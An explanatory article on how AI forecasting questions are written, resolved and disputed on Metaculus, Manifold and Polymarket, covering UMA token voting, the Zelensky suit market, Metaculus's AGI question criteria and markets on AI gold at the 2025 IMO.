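# Resolution criteria for AI forecasting questions: how questions about AGI and AI milestones are settled and disputed

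## How a forecasting question is written and settled

A forecasting question is about something still unknown and is worded precisely enough for someone to declare an answer later. An example is whether an AI system will win gold at a mathematics Olympiad by the end of a given year. People answer with probabilities, which websites combine into a single number. Many of the figures that circulate about when AI will reach some milestone come from such questions. Resolution criteria are the written conditions under which a site settles, or "resolves", a question.

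On Metaculus, a forecasting platform, users enter probabilities directly. The site publishes a median weighted towards recent forecasts, which it calls the community prediction, and scores each user once the question resolves. Manifold and Polymarket are prediction markets, which Astral Codex Ten's *Prediction Market FAQ* compares to stock markets for beliefs about the future. Traders buy shares in an outcome. If a Yes share pays $1 when the market resolves Yes and nothing when it resolves No, a trader who puts the chance of Yes at 60% should pay up to 60 cents for it, so people read the price as a probability.

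### The parts of a question

Polymarket's "Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?", opened in May 2025, has all the usual parts of a forecasting question and later became one of the site's most notorious disputes. Its title is the headline question, the short version that readers see and quote, and the criteria appeared underneath. According to the text on Accrue's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?*, the market would resolve Yes if someone photographed or filmed Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, in a suit between May 22 and June 30, 2025. The images had to be authentic and published within the same dates, or the market would resolve No. The criteria did not define a suit. Polymarket named "a consensus of credible reporting" as the resolution source, meaning the website, body or publication that decides the facts.

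Operationalization means replacing a vague idea with conditions that people can check, and it is most of the skill of writing a question. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* ask question writers to define their terms, pick an authoritative source, plan for edge cases and for the source disappearing, and make sure the title doesn't mislead readers about the criteria. They also recommend a test from Philip Tetlock, a political scientist who studies forecasting, which is whether a true clairvoyant could say definitively if the criteria came true. One of their examples of a question that struggles with this test is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?", because it gives no way to tell one type of AI goal from another. They suggest asking several narrower questions instead. The suit market had precise dates and a rule against doctored images, but a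 clairvoyant still couldn't have settled it without knowing what counted as a suit.

A question also needs a deadline for the event, which can differ from the date when forecasting stops and from the date of the ruling. The suit market's deadline was June 30, and the ruling came in July. The resolver has the final say on the outcome and may be platform staff, the question's author, a panel or a vote of token holders. The resolver usually picks Yes or No for a Yes-or-No question, and a number or a date for others. Sometimes the resolver can instead close the question without an answer, which is called annulment, though the term varies by platform. A clarification is a note on the criteria added after forecasting or trading has begun. It helps newcomers but can hurt people who had already committed to a different reading.

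### Metaculus and Manifold

Only administrators can resolve public questions on Metaculus, and under the competition rules Metaculus decides "at its sole discretion". In its FAQ, however, Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. Forecasters agreed to have their accuracy judged by the criteria, so staff follow a reasonable interpretation of them whenever they can. The criteria take precedence if they conflict with the question's background section. If a named source shuts down or becomes inadequate, staff look for a functional equivalent unless the question rules that out. For a small number of high-impact questions, Metaculus appoints a Resolution Council, an individual or group with authority to decide the resolution.

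Metaculus annuls questions under two labels. It uses "Ambiguous" when the facts are unclear, for instance because press reports conflict, and "Annulled", an option since April 2023, when the facts are clear but the question did not cover them. Questions with either label do not count towards anyone's score. Administrators may clarify an open question, typically when it is new, when its criteria contradict each other, or when the clarification adds detail without much changing the meaning. They can also re-resolve a question after discovering an error. Forecasters mostly stand to lose points and rank. Tournaments also offer cash prizes, but a correction made after Metaculus has announced the winners will not generally change who gets paid.

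Manifold lets whoever created a market decide how it resolves. The creator is usually an ordinary user and sometimes the company itself. Creators may use their own judgment, so the site can host questions as subjective as whether the creator will enjoy something. Traders bet mana, a play currency that they can't convert into cash. Manifold's *Guidance for running a market* tells creators to clarify vague criteria and not to exploit technicalities in their own markets.

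Manifold's moderators can overrule a market's creator only in limited cases. Their guide lets them correct a ruling that everyone agrees contradicts the criteria. If the ruling is defensible, "even if poorly", they may comment but should leave it alone, with exceptions for fraud and for creators who repeatedly profit from their own unclear rulings. When an inactive creator leaves behind a market with unclear criteria, three moderators must all agree on a reading. If they can't, they resolve the market "N/A", which only moderators and staff can do. This annuls the market, returning traders' mana and taking back profits from earlier sales. A Manifold price therefore depends partly on how reasonable the market's creator is, and traders may not know that person.

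### Polymarket and the UMA oracle

Polymarket trades in real money, and a winning share pays $1. In its documentation Polymarket tells traders that the title describes the question while the rules define how it resolves. The company does not normally apply those rules itself on its international site. It relies on UMA, a blockchain protocol whose token holders vote on contested facts. (Markets on short-term price movements settle automatically from a price feed. On Polymarket US, the company's separate American exchange, staff check the criteria, as Polymarket Guide's *What is an Oracle?* explains.)

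A blockchain oracle is a service that supplies a program with facts about the outside world. UMA's oracle is called "optimistic" because it accepts a proposed outcome unless someone disputes it. A market goes through the following steps.

1. A proposer submits an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. Proposers who are right recover the bond and earn a reward. Those who are wrong, or too early, lose it.
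2. A challenge window of two hours opens. Anyone can dispute the proposal by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the market resolves as proposed.
3. A first dispute does not send the market to a binding vote. It opens a second round, with a new proposal and a new challenge window.
4. If someone disputes the second proposal too, the question goes to UMA's token holders, after 24 to 48 hours in which both sides post evidence on UMA's Discord server.
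5. Token holders vote over about 48 hours, and the market pays out according to the result.

In some Polymarket markets, only whitelisted addresses can now make the proposal in the first step, though Polymarket's documentation still lists "anyone" as the proposer. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) describes the September 2025 change that lets Polymarket apply this restriction market by market. UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist* requires an address to have made at least five proposals in the past six months and to have an accuracy above 95%. Anyone can still dispute a proposal. The third step also works differently in the newer version of Polymarket, according to OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026), a security review of its contracts. The first disputed proposal still goes to a token vote, but the replacement round, not that vote, settles the market.

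UMA's *Voting* describes a vote with two phases. For 24 hours, holders who have staked their tokens submit encrypted votes, and over the next 24 they reveal them, so nobody can copy another voter. Polymarket Guide's *What is UMA?* lists their options as No, Yes, "Unknown / 50-50" and "Too Early". According to UMA's *FAQs*, an option wins if 65% of staked tokens back it and at least five million tokens are voted. Otherwise the vote rolls over to another round. Holders who miss a vote or choose a losing option forfeit 0.1% of their stake, which is shared among the voters who matched the result. A voter therefore earns money by predicting how the others will vote. UMA's designers expect independent voters to converge on the truth, which is more plausible for a football score than for the meaning of a disputed word.

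Polymarket can influence a vote by publishing clarifications as "Additional context", but under its own rules these cannot change the fundamental intent of a question. Polymarket cannot override the result, according to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026), although OpenZeppelin's audit mentions a way for a Polymarket administrator or arbitrator to settle a market that the oracle cannot process. The two-dispute procedure was still in use in December 2026, when traders challenged two successive Yes proposals on a bitcoin market, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026). The amount at stake can be far larger than the usual bond. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a dispute over whether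 an interim agreement satisfied the word "permanent".

### The Zelensky suit market

At the White House in February 2025, a reporter asked Zelensky why he was not wearing a suit. He replied that he would wear a *kostium* once the war was over. Polymarket Guide's *Market Overview* points out that the Ukrainian word can also mean a uniform or a coordinated outfit. Polymarket's first suit market covered April 17 to May 31 and had the same wording as the later one apart from the dates. Struct's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before June?* puts its volume at about $2 million. Zelensky wore a suit-like outfit in May, but UMA's voters decided that it was not a suit, and the market resolved No.

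On June 24 Zelensky came to a NATO summit in The Hague in a black blazer, a collared shirt and suit trousers. Most outlets covering the event called this a suit, according to DL News' *Polymarket bettors clash over $14m Zelenskyy suit dispute*. Traders holding Yes shares argued that this settled the question because the criteria relied on press reports, not voters' own views of the outfit. The No side replied that the blazer was more stylised than an ordinary suit jacket and that he wore no tie. The May ruling, on an outfit that looked much the same, also supported their case.

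In Polymarket's Zelenskyy suit market, a Yes answer was proposed on July 1 and disputed. After nine days and several disputes, the final outcome was No, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. Under UMA's procedure, the first Yes was a proposal open to challenge, though news reports described the resolution as having flipped. Losing traders accused large token holders of manipulating the vote, which UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur denied.

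The May ruling probably mattered even though nothing in the criteria made it binding. Voters who end up in the minority lose money, so they have to guess how the others will vote, and an earlier decision on nearly identical wording is an easy one for them all to follow.

Trading volume rose from about $14 million when DL News first reported the dispute to $242 million at the close, with more than 57% of the trading in the last six days. By then the deadline had passed and the photographs of Zelensky's clothes were public, so those traders were betting on the vote.

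People who argue about such cases often contrast the letter of the criteria, meaning what they literally say, with the spirit, meaning what the question was evidently meant to find out. The Yes side had the better case on the letter, because the source was credible reporting and most reports said "suit". The spirit is less clear. If the point was whether Zelensky would give up military dress for conventional formal wear, the blazer was only a partial change. A menswear expert told Wired, as quoted by The Defiant, that the outfit met the technical definition but that "most people would not think of that as a suit".

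More careful platforms such as Metaculus have the same problem. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* wrote that it is not uncommon for Metaculus questions to resolve against the fairly clear answer because of what most people would consider a technicality. This can also happen to Metaculus's long-running questions on when general AI will arrive, since their criteria have to stand in for a concept with no generally accepted definition.

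### What a price forecasts

Anyone who will be paid or scored according to a ruling has reason to forecast the ruling. Manifold puts it in just those terms: a price of 75% means traders see a 75% chance that the market "will resolve YES". How far this differs from the chance of the event depends on three quantities. Let p be the probability that the event happens, in the sense a reader of the headline would give it. Let a be the probability of a Yes ruling if it does happen, and b the probability of a Yes ruling if it does not. The two routes to Yes exclude each other, so their probabilities add:

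P(resolves Yes) = p·a + (1 − p)·b

With a perfect resolver and perfect criteria, a is 1 and b is 0, so the price equals p. Suppose instead that an event has a 70% chance of happening (p = 0.7), the criteria are so strict that only 40% of the ways it could happen would earn a Yes (a = 0.4), and a false Yes is impossible (b = 0). The price should then be 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. A reader who sees 28% under the headline will conclude that the event is unlikely, although the traders who set the price think it more likely than not. The reader can't work out the event's probability from the price alone, because an event with a 10% chance and loose criteria (a = 1, b = 0.2) would also be priced at 28%.

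Annulment also makes forecasts slightly harder to interpret. Metaculus does not score annulled questions, so forecasters there do best by giving the probability of Yes assuming the question is not annulled. On Polymarket, a 50-50 ruling pays half a dollar per share, so the price of a Yes share includes half the probability of such a ruling.

Occasionally the event is known to have happened, and the market price then reflects only a. Polymarket ran a market on whether Strategy, a company known for holding bitcoin, would sell any by May 31, 2026. On June 1 the company disclosed in a regulatory filing that it had sold 32 bitcoin between May 26 and May 31. Two proposals of No followed, traders disputed both, and the question went to UMA's voters. Polymarket posted a clarification for the voters that confirmation from outside the market's timeframe did not qualify. The Defiant reported that Yes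 shares then stood at 12 cents. Because the sale was on record, p was effectively 1 and the formula reduces to a. Traders were therefore putting the chance of a Yes ruling at roughly one in eight, even though the sale had happened.

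## Metaculus's questions on when general AI will arrive

Metaculus has two long-running questions on when general AI will arrive, and people often quote their medians as forecasts of artificial general intelligence, or AGI. AGI usually means an AI that can do most of the intellectual tasks a person can. The older question, no. 3479, opened in January 2020. Expert surveys at the time gave dates from about 2040 to well past 2100, and Anthony (2020) asked Metaculus users for a narrower estimate in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*.

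The criteria replace "weakly general" with four tests, which a typical college-educated person should find easy. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the wording as it stood in March 2023. The system must do all of the following:

1. Pass a Turing test reliably, under conditions like those for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize. In a Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation.
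2. Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as the Winogrande dataset. These puzzles turn on common sense. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, the system has to work out what "it" refers to.
3. Reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages. In 2016 that took a score of 600 out of 800.
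4. Learn the 1984 Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

A single "unified" system has to do all this, which rules out a bundle of specialised programs behind one interface. The system should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for instance, or describe what it sees while playing.

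Either a public demonstration or a "confident credible statement" from the system's developers can settle the question. If people contest the result, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote, whereas staff normally rule on Metaculus questions. The answer is the date on which someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, even if the ruling comes much later.

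### The Turing test

Hugh Loebner, an American businessman, launched the Loebner Prize in 1990 as a yearly contest for human-like chatbots. Until 2018, the finals had four judges and four rounds, and in each round a judge questioned one bot and one person for 25 minutes, according to *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a LessWrong post from May 2023. No program ever won the silver medal. The organisers held the contest once more in 2019, without judges, and then ended it.

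Metaculus' separate question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) resolved as Ambiguous in March 2025. No. 3479 does not depend on the prize continuing, because it requires only a test of the same type, but someone still has to decide what such a test involves. The pass mark is also uncertain. The LessWrong post and the International Herald Tribune (2001) both put it at half the judges, while a former judge writing in Canterbury Christ Church University's *Who's there?* puts it at three out of four.

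The difference matters because even a perfect imitation would sometimes fail by chance. If a bot were so convincing that each of the four judges could only guess, it would fool at least two of them with probability 11/16 (69%) and at least three with probability 5/16 (31%). Neither figure seems high enough to count as "reliably" passing.

The best evidence that models can pass comes from Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen's study, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Interrogators had five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine, then picked the one they thought was human. They picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time and LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time when the models were instructed to adopt a human-like persona. They picked GPT-4o, without the persona instructions, 21% of the time, slightly less often than ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. GPT-4.5 would win silver about 94% of the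 time under the half rule and 70% under the stricter one if its rate held with Loebner judges.

The main dispute is whether the rate would hold. Metaculus administrators have interpreted the criterion as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, partly because past Loebner judges asked the bots Winograd-style questions. The LessWrong post calls this the hardest of the four tests because a judge who finds a weak point can keep pressing on it. Judges could also ask both participants to say something that AI companies' usage rules forbid. A person might comply, but a commercial model would usually refuse, which would reveal which participant is the AI. The criteria don't prevent a developer from removing those refusals for the test.

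*Who are you?* (2026) reviews earlier Turing test results and finds that they depend heavily on the prompt. In one experiment, GPT-4 with its best prompt passed as human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people. In another, more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats, and those talking to a bot recognised it 60% of the time. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which reuses the conversations from Jones and Bergen's study of 284 people, reports that participants who said they knew a lot about language models were not consistently better at spotting them. This weakens the case that informed judges would easily spot a chatbot, although judges can know about chatbots without having practised spotting them.

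GPT-4.5 has therefore passed a standard Turing test, but nobody has shown that any model passes a long one with expert judges. In December 2024, the Metaculus question *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* was awaiting resolution, with a community prediction of 60%.

The test may also measure the wrong thing. Steve Worswick, who created the 2018 Loebner winner Mitsuku, pointed out that a bot that knows the exact population of Norway seems less human than one that has no idea. Passing therefore depends partly on a system hiding its abilities.

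### The two written tests

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, posted that models had met three of the four criteria, leaving only the Atari game. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd test and GPT-4 with the SAT.

The SAT claim is right about the score. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 in mathematics, well above the 600 that the criteria mention. The Winograd claim is weaker, because GPT-3 came close to 90% on the original puzzles but scored only about 78% on Winogrande, the harder dataset that the criteria give as an example. Today's far stronger models would very probably score above 90%, so this mistake has little effect on whether the question can resolve. Mollick also credits three different models with passing the tests, but the question requires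 one system to pass them all. A current model could probably pass both written tests, which leaves the Turing test and the game.

### Montezuma's Revenge

The player explores a pyramid, collecting keys and avoiding traps. Points are rare, so a program that learns by trial and error gets little feedback. Completing the first level does not satisfy the criterion. According to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), a player needs three of the four keys to finish the level and can do so after visiting only 15 of the 24 rooms.

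Specialised programs do reach all 24 rooms, but slowly. *TopoExplore* (2026) compares a new exploration method with Go-Explore, an established algorithm that returns to promising places it remembers. Each reached the last room in about 60% of runs, and the successful runs took a median of 42 to 43 million frames. At the Atari's 60 frames a second, that is nearly 200 hours of play, about twice the 100-hour limit. Neither program can hold a conversation or sit an SAT, so even a faster version wouldn't count as a unified system.

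General models might now be able to do it. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra won NetHack, a notoriously difficult dungeon game, on its third attempt in September 2026. The model had written its own software for playing and could consult the game's source code. It played through a text terminal, whereas the Metaculus criterion allows only visual inputs and standard controls. The win shows that a general model can plan through a very long game, but not that it can time jumps from a moving picture.

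Earlier models had trouble with the visual side. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* tested Operator, OpenAI's computer-using agent, and found that it struggled with spatial relationships. It also described no. 3479 as having seemed "resolved in spirit" since 2020, when GPT-3 and the Atari-playing program Agent57 appeared. But those were two separate systems, and the word "unified" rules out combining them.

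The criteria also leave open what counts as learning the game. A language model has probably read walkthroughs of *Montezuma's Revenge* before it plays. The March 2023 wording limits how many SAT exams a system may have seen in training but sets no similar limit for material about the game. A panel would have to decide whether "just visual inputs" rules out using knowledge from walkthroughs.

Question 3479 was still open in late October 2026. This may be partly because AI companies have little to gain from showing their best models playing a 1984 game.

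### How the wording changed

Early copies of question 3479 define "an artificial general intelligence" as a system that passes the four tests. By March 2023, "AI system" had replaced that phrase. The change left the requirements the same but made the criteria less of a claim about what AGI is.

A more important edit, made by March 2026, removed a limit on training data. The March 2023 text had required that the data contain fewer than ten SAT exams, though it allowed other mathematics problems if they were arguably distinct. The limit was a reasonable way to test whether a system could reason about unfamiliar problems, but it was poorly suited to large language models. Their developers train them on vast amounts of web text and seldom publish a full list of it, so outsiders could hardly have checked the number of exams.

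Removing the limit made the question easier to resolve, but it also changed what forecasters were predicting. Someone who had predicted a late date because language models could never meet the limit now had a worse forecast, despite having misjudged nothing. Deleting a requirement also goes further than the clarifications Metaculus normally allows.

### The "general AI" question

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who works on AI timelines, wrote the second question, no. 5121. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) opened in August of that year and sets a higher bar. A single system must do the following:

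1. Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, with judges trying to unmask it through difficult questions. Participants can exchange images and audio as well as text.
2. Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, when given suitable robotic hardware and human-readable instructions.
3. Average at least 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with at least 75% in every subject.
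4. Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming tasks, on the first attempt.

This text has changed too. MMLU came out in September 2020 and APPS in May 2021, so both thresholds must have been added after the question opened.

The panel also has a larger role in no. 5121. For no. 3479, the author and two experts vote only if people contest a result. According to the copy of the criteria in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, their vote can resolve no. 5121 on its own, as can a demonstration or a developer's statement.

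Critics disagree about whether these definitions ask too much or too little. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* will resolve according to whether its creator would call the system that meets Metaculus's criteria AGI. The creator worries that a rigid model could meet them without being able to develop truly new capabilities for itself. In April 2026, traders put the chance that the question is too weak at 76%, though very few people had traded. The software researcher Andy Matuschak already considers GPT-4 "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" because it matches a well-educated teenager on most short intellectual tasks. He regards even Metaculus's definition of weak AGI as stronger than this standard.

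Some of the requirements could also delay resolution for reasons that have little to do with general intelligence. An AI that could do every office job but couldn't control robotic hands would fail no. 5121. MMLU's answer key contains many errors, especially in virology, so a system that answered every question correctly might still score below the required 75% in that subject.

Barnett later wrote a question about the Turing test alone, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). "Long" means at least two hours. "Informed" means that the judges and human participants have an expert understanding of AI and how it fails. "Adversarial" means that the judges try in good faith to expose the machine while the human participants try to prove they are human. These definitions address most of the disputes about the Loebner criterion.

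In October 2025 the median for this question was May 2029, about four years earlier than the median for no. 5121. The Turing test in no. 5121 is if anything easier than this one, so forecasters seem to have expected another of its requirements to take longer, most likely the model car. The comparison is rough because only 175 people had forecast on the Turing-test question, against about 1,800 on no. 5121.

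### How the forecasts have moved

In May 2023, forecasters gave a 25% chance that a system would meet all the criteria of question 3479 by July 2024. The later medians below come from stored copies of the two questions, one of which is Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), and from a March 2026 copy kept by Longterm Wiki.

| Date of copy | No. 3479, "weakly general AI" | No. 5121, "general AI" |
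|---|---|---|
| February 22, 2025 | – | April 4, 2030 |
| July 18, 2025 | May 2, 2027 | – |
| Around October 30, 2025 | October 17, 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 15, 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| October 26, 2026 | September 3, 2027 | November 8, 2030 |

In the year to October 2026, the median forecast for general AI moved more than two and a half years earlier, while the median for weakly general AI (no. 3479) moved by only six weeks. Models improved greatly over that year, so the second date would probably have moved further if forecasters had seen the question as a measure of general ability. They were probably mostly forecasting when someone would demonstrate the Atari game, or when a panel would accept that a model had passed the Turing test.

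In the October 2026 copy, a quarter of the probability for no. 3479 lay before September 23, 2026, a date that had already passed. Some of those forecasts may have been out of date, but forecasters may also have thought a panel might later decide that an existing system had met the criteria.

### Questions that depend on a definition of AGI

Metaculus also has a series of questions whose titles begin "Five years after AGI". In October 2026 its forecasts included a 1% chance that humans will be extinct by that point, and a US employment-to-population ratio of 39.7%, compared with about 60% in recent years. When the five years begin depends on how AGI is defined. The titles don't define it, so readers have to check each question's criteria before comparing its forecast with anything else.

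Going by the October 2026 medians, the choice moves the date by about three years, from September 2032 (five years after weakly general AI) to November 2035 (five years after general AI). The forecasts should also differ because a system that can assemble a complicated model from instructions and write good software seems more likely to take over jobs than one that has only passed the four weaker tests.

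A badly chosen starting point can also distort a forecast about the speed of progress. Metaculus has another question on how many months will separate "(weak) AGI" from the first superintelligent AI, and its median forecast in October 2026 was 28.1 months. If the starting point depends on no. 3479 and the Atari game delays that question's resolution by a year, the measured gap shrinks by a year even though AI has developed no faster.

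Manifold users have built markets on these definitions too. *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* linked to no. 3479 but made the outcome depend on whether industry experts agreed that someone had achieved it. One trader bet No because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the "unified" requirement, while another objected that industry experts are biased. *AGI When?* supplies the date for a large countdown clock on Manifold's AI page. It resolves to the year in which an AI can pass a high-quality adversarial Turing test, and for details of the test it refers traders to a Barnett question on Metaculus or to a bet between the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor.

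## AI milestones settled by a named source: Olympiad medals, leaderboards and announcements

The panels for Metaculus's two AGI questions may have to judge whether a system is generally capable. Many other AI questions rely on an outside source, such as a competition, a leaderboard or a company's own announcements, so the resolver only has to look up what the source reported. But the source may cover something narrower than the question's headline, or never report on the event at all.

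### The 2025 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the most prestigious mathematics contest for school students. Contestants sit two 4.5-hour exams, each with three problems worth seven points apiece. The gold medal cutoff depends on how contestants do that year, and in 2025 it was 35 out of 42. About 10% of contestants won gold, according to Dawn (2025).

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that its experimental language model had scored 35 points. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, notes that both models solved the first five problems and failed the sixth.

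Google DeepMind took part by invitation, and the IMO's own graders marked its answers. OpenAI did not enter. It ran its model on the published problems and said three former medalists had independently marked each proof and agreed on every score. The IMO therefore couldn't verify OpenAI's result, according to Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI chatbots claim gold at International Math Olympiad*. Neither company received a medal, since those go to students.

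The mathematician Terence Tao warned at the time that results depend heavily on the format. He said a team of students would do far better if its leader could give them hints, let them work together or hand in only the best of several attempts. He also said he would not comment on self-reported AI results unless the company had disclosed its method before the contest. Anyone writing a market on the IMO had to decide the same details in advance, and their choices varied.

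### Polymarket's two sources

Accrue's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2025?* reproduces a Polymarket market that would resolve Yes if any AI "gets a gold medal" by December 31, 2025. But Polymarket also named two resolution sources, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize. The market would resolve Yes if either source showed that an AI had won its challenge or prize.

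Both sources have their own conditions. The IMO Grand Challenge is a proposal to build an AI that can win gold by writing proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The AI's developers must release it as open source before the first day of the contest, so that outsiders can be sure it hasn't seen the problems. The AIMO Prize is also for open-source models, and a Manifold trader described its second-round problems as a level below the IMO's.

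OpenAI and Google had used unreleased models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language, so the models could not meet the Grand Challenge's conditions however well they did. On Polymarket, No last traded at 99.9 cents.

Holders of Yes shares could still argue that the rules made a win reported by either source sufficient for a Yes, but not necessary, and that the opening sentence mentioned only a gold medal. But a resolution source is supposed to decide the facts, and neither of these sources was set up to record a gold-level score by a private model.

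A later Polymarket market, *Nothing Ever Happens AI Edition*, listed "AI wins IMO gold medal" among events that might occur between September 19 and December 31, 2025. That year's Olympiad had taken place in July, so an AI had no contest left to win in that period. The market last traded at a 99.9% chance that nothing on the list would happen.

### The Yudkowsky–Christiano bet

The AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano discussed the Grand Challenge in November 2021, during a longer argument about whether AI progress would be gradual or sudden. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would be good enough to win gold by the end of 2025, while Christiano settled on 8%. Yudkowsky objected to the open-source condition, calling it a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could stop people from recognising a real capability.

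Yudkowsky and Christiano staked credibility rather than money. Yudkowsky had thought an AI winning gold twice as likely as Christiano had, so if one did, someone who had trusted them equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. If none did, that person should give Christiano only about 1.1 times as much weight as Yudkowsky (0.92/0.84). Christiano later cautioned that neither of them had thought about the question carefully enough to justify updates this large.

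Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* turned the disagreement into a market, which would resolve Yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. The market's creator confirmed that one acknowledgement would be enough even if the other man disagreed, although he would first wait for them to confer. One trader complained that this rule biased the market towards Yes.

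The two men had also predicted slightly different things. Christiano's forecast was about an AI built before the Olympiad, while Yudkowsky's was about "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". Solutions to IMO problems appear online almost immediately, so a model trained in the autumn could have memorised them. In early 2025, traders on Manifold also argued over whether a new model could meet the market's criteria by solving the 2024 problems. Christiano replied that he would now judge only by the 2025 contest.

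Before the contest he also spelled out what "built before the IMO" meant to him:

- The developers must have written the software.
- The computers that would run it must physically exist.
- Someone must have chosen the software and settings for the attempt.

Developers could not adjust the system after seeing the problems, or make a hundred full attempts and report the best. The system had to finish each day's problems within 4.5 hours. If a company made its attempt within a week of the contest, and there was no clear sign that it had adjusted the system after a failure, he would give it the benefit of the doubt. He would also accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

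By this standard, both companies appear to have succeeded. The exams were on July 15 and 16. OpenAI announced its result on July 19 and Google on July 21, and both said their models had kept to the students' time limits. The market's price jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement, and one trader who had bet on gold later reported a profit, which suggests the market resolved Yes.

Some copies of the page instead show a resolution of N/A on December 9. Those copies date from before the 2025 Olympiad, so the N/A can't have been a ruling on that contest. It probably applied to a "sweepstakes" version, which Manifold had briefly offered for real money and then closed. When a trader asked why, the reply was that the criteria were "not really good enough" for such a market.

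Christiano had also put a 4% chance on an AI solving the hardest problem, which under his rules was the sixth in 2025, but no AI solved it. Whether one did matters because that year's problems were unusually uneven in difficulty. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who rated the five solved problems at 25 or lower and the sixth at 50. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had five problems rated that low.

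Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, concluded that the gold medals revealed little about new mathematical abilities. It was more impressed by the models' reliability, because each had one chance to submit and produced five proofs without a logical gap. Even a market with perfect criteria would have been a better guide to whether AI could reach 35 points in 2025 than to how good it had become at mathematics.

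### Other versions on Manifold

Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* avoided most of these problems. It required a gold-level score on the 2025 problems under the students' time limits, without internet access, and a report in reliable publications by August 20. The short deadline left little time for the solutions to leak into a model's training data. The question accepted proofs in Lean or ordinary language and did not require the model to be open source. Google's result seems to meet all the conditions.

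Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) instead required that people outside the developer could have used the model. Its creator resolved it No on July 29, citing results from MathArena, a project that tests models on recent competition problems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best among the public models in those tests. According to Epoch AI, it solved one medium-difficulty problem and earned significant partial credit on two others.

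A trader objected that a new paper had reported gold-level solutions from Gemini 2.5 Pro with special prompting. The creator replied that the paper's researchers had given the model hints and sampled one solution 20 times. Once solutions are public, people who know them can steer a model towards the right approach, even unintentionally. The creator promised that if the same prompts brought the same models to gold, or close to it, on the 2026 problems, Yes bettors would get twice what they would have won.

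This was a reasonable way to separate a good prompting method from a leaked answer, but putting it in the criteria would have been fairer. The important distinction was whether the person writing the hints knew the solutions. A ban on all hints would have been too strict, since Google had also given its gold-winning model general tips for IMO problems.

Two smaller markets differed even more. Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* accepted models that were publicly available or described in detail in a public paper before the contest. It also allowed tests after the problems came out. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* covered several school Olympiads, and its only stated requirement was that the AI "must win Gold".

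The table compares all six. Ṁ stands for mana, and each volume comes from the same copy of the market as the price or ruling.

| Market | Deciding condition | Ruling or price | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | The IMO Grand Challenge or AIMO Prize shows a win | 99.9% No in the last trades | $1 million |
| Manifold, Yudkowsky–Christiano | Either man acknowledges success | 45% Yes just before the contest | Ṁ5 million |
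| Manifold, time limits | Gold-level score in the students' time, reported within a month | 38% Yes just before the contest | Ṁ280,000 |
| Manifold, public access | Outsiders could use the model before the contest | Resolved No | Ṁ10,000 |
| Manifold, published model | Model released or described before the contest | 5% Yes | Ṁ1,933 |
| Manifold, several Olympiads | The AI "must win Gold" | Resolved Yes for the IMO | Ṁ1,556 across all Olympiads |

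The last market is worded almost the same as the opening sentence of Polymarket's rules. That market didn't require a named source to confirm the result, so its creator was able to accept the companies' scores as gold.

### What the prices meant before the contest

Some months before the contest, a trader on the Manifold market with time limits noticed that real-money markets gave gold a 30% chance, compared with 70% on Manifold. Another trader suggested that the real-money markets were probably about an open-source AI.

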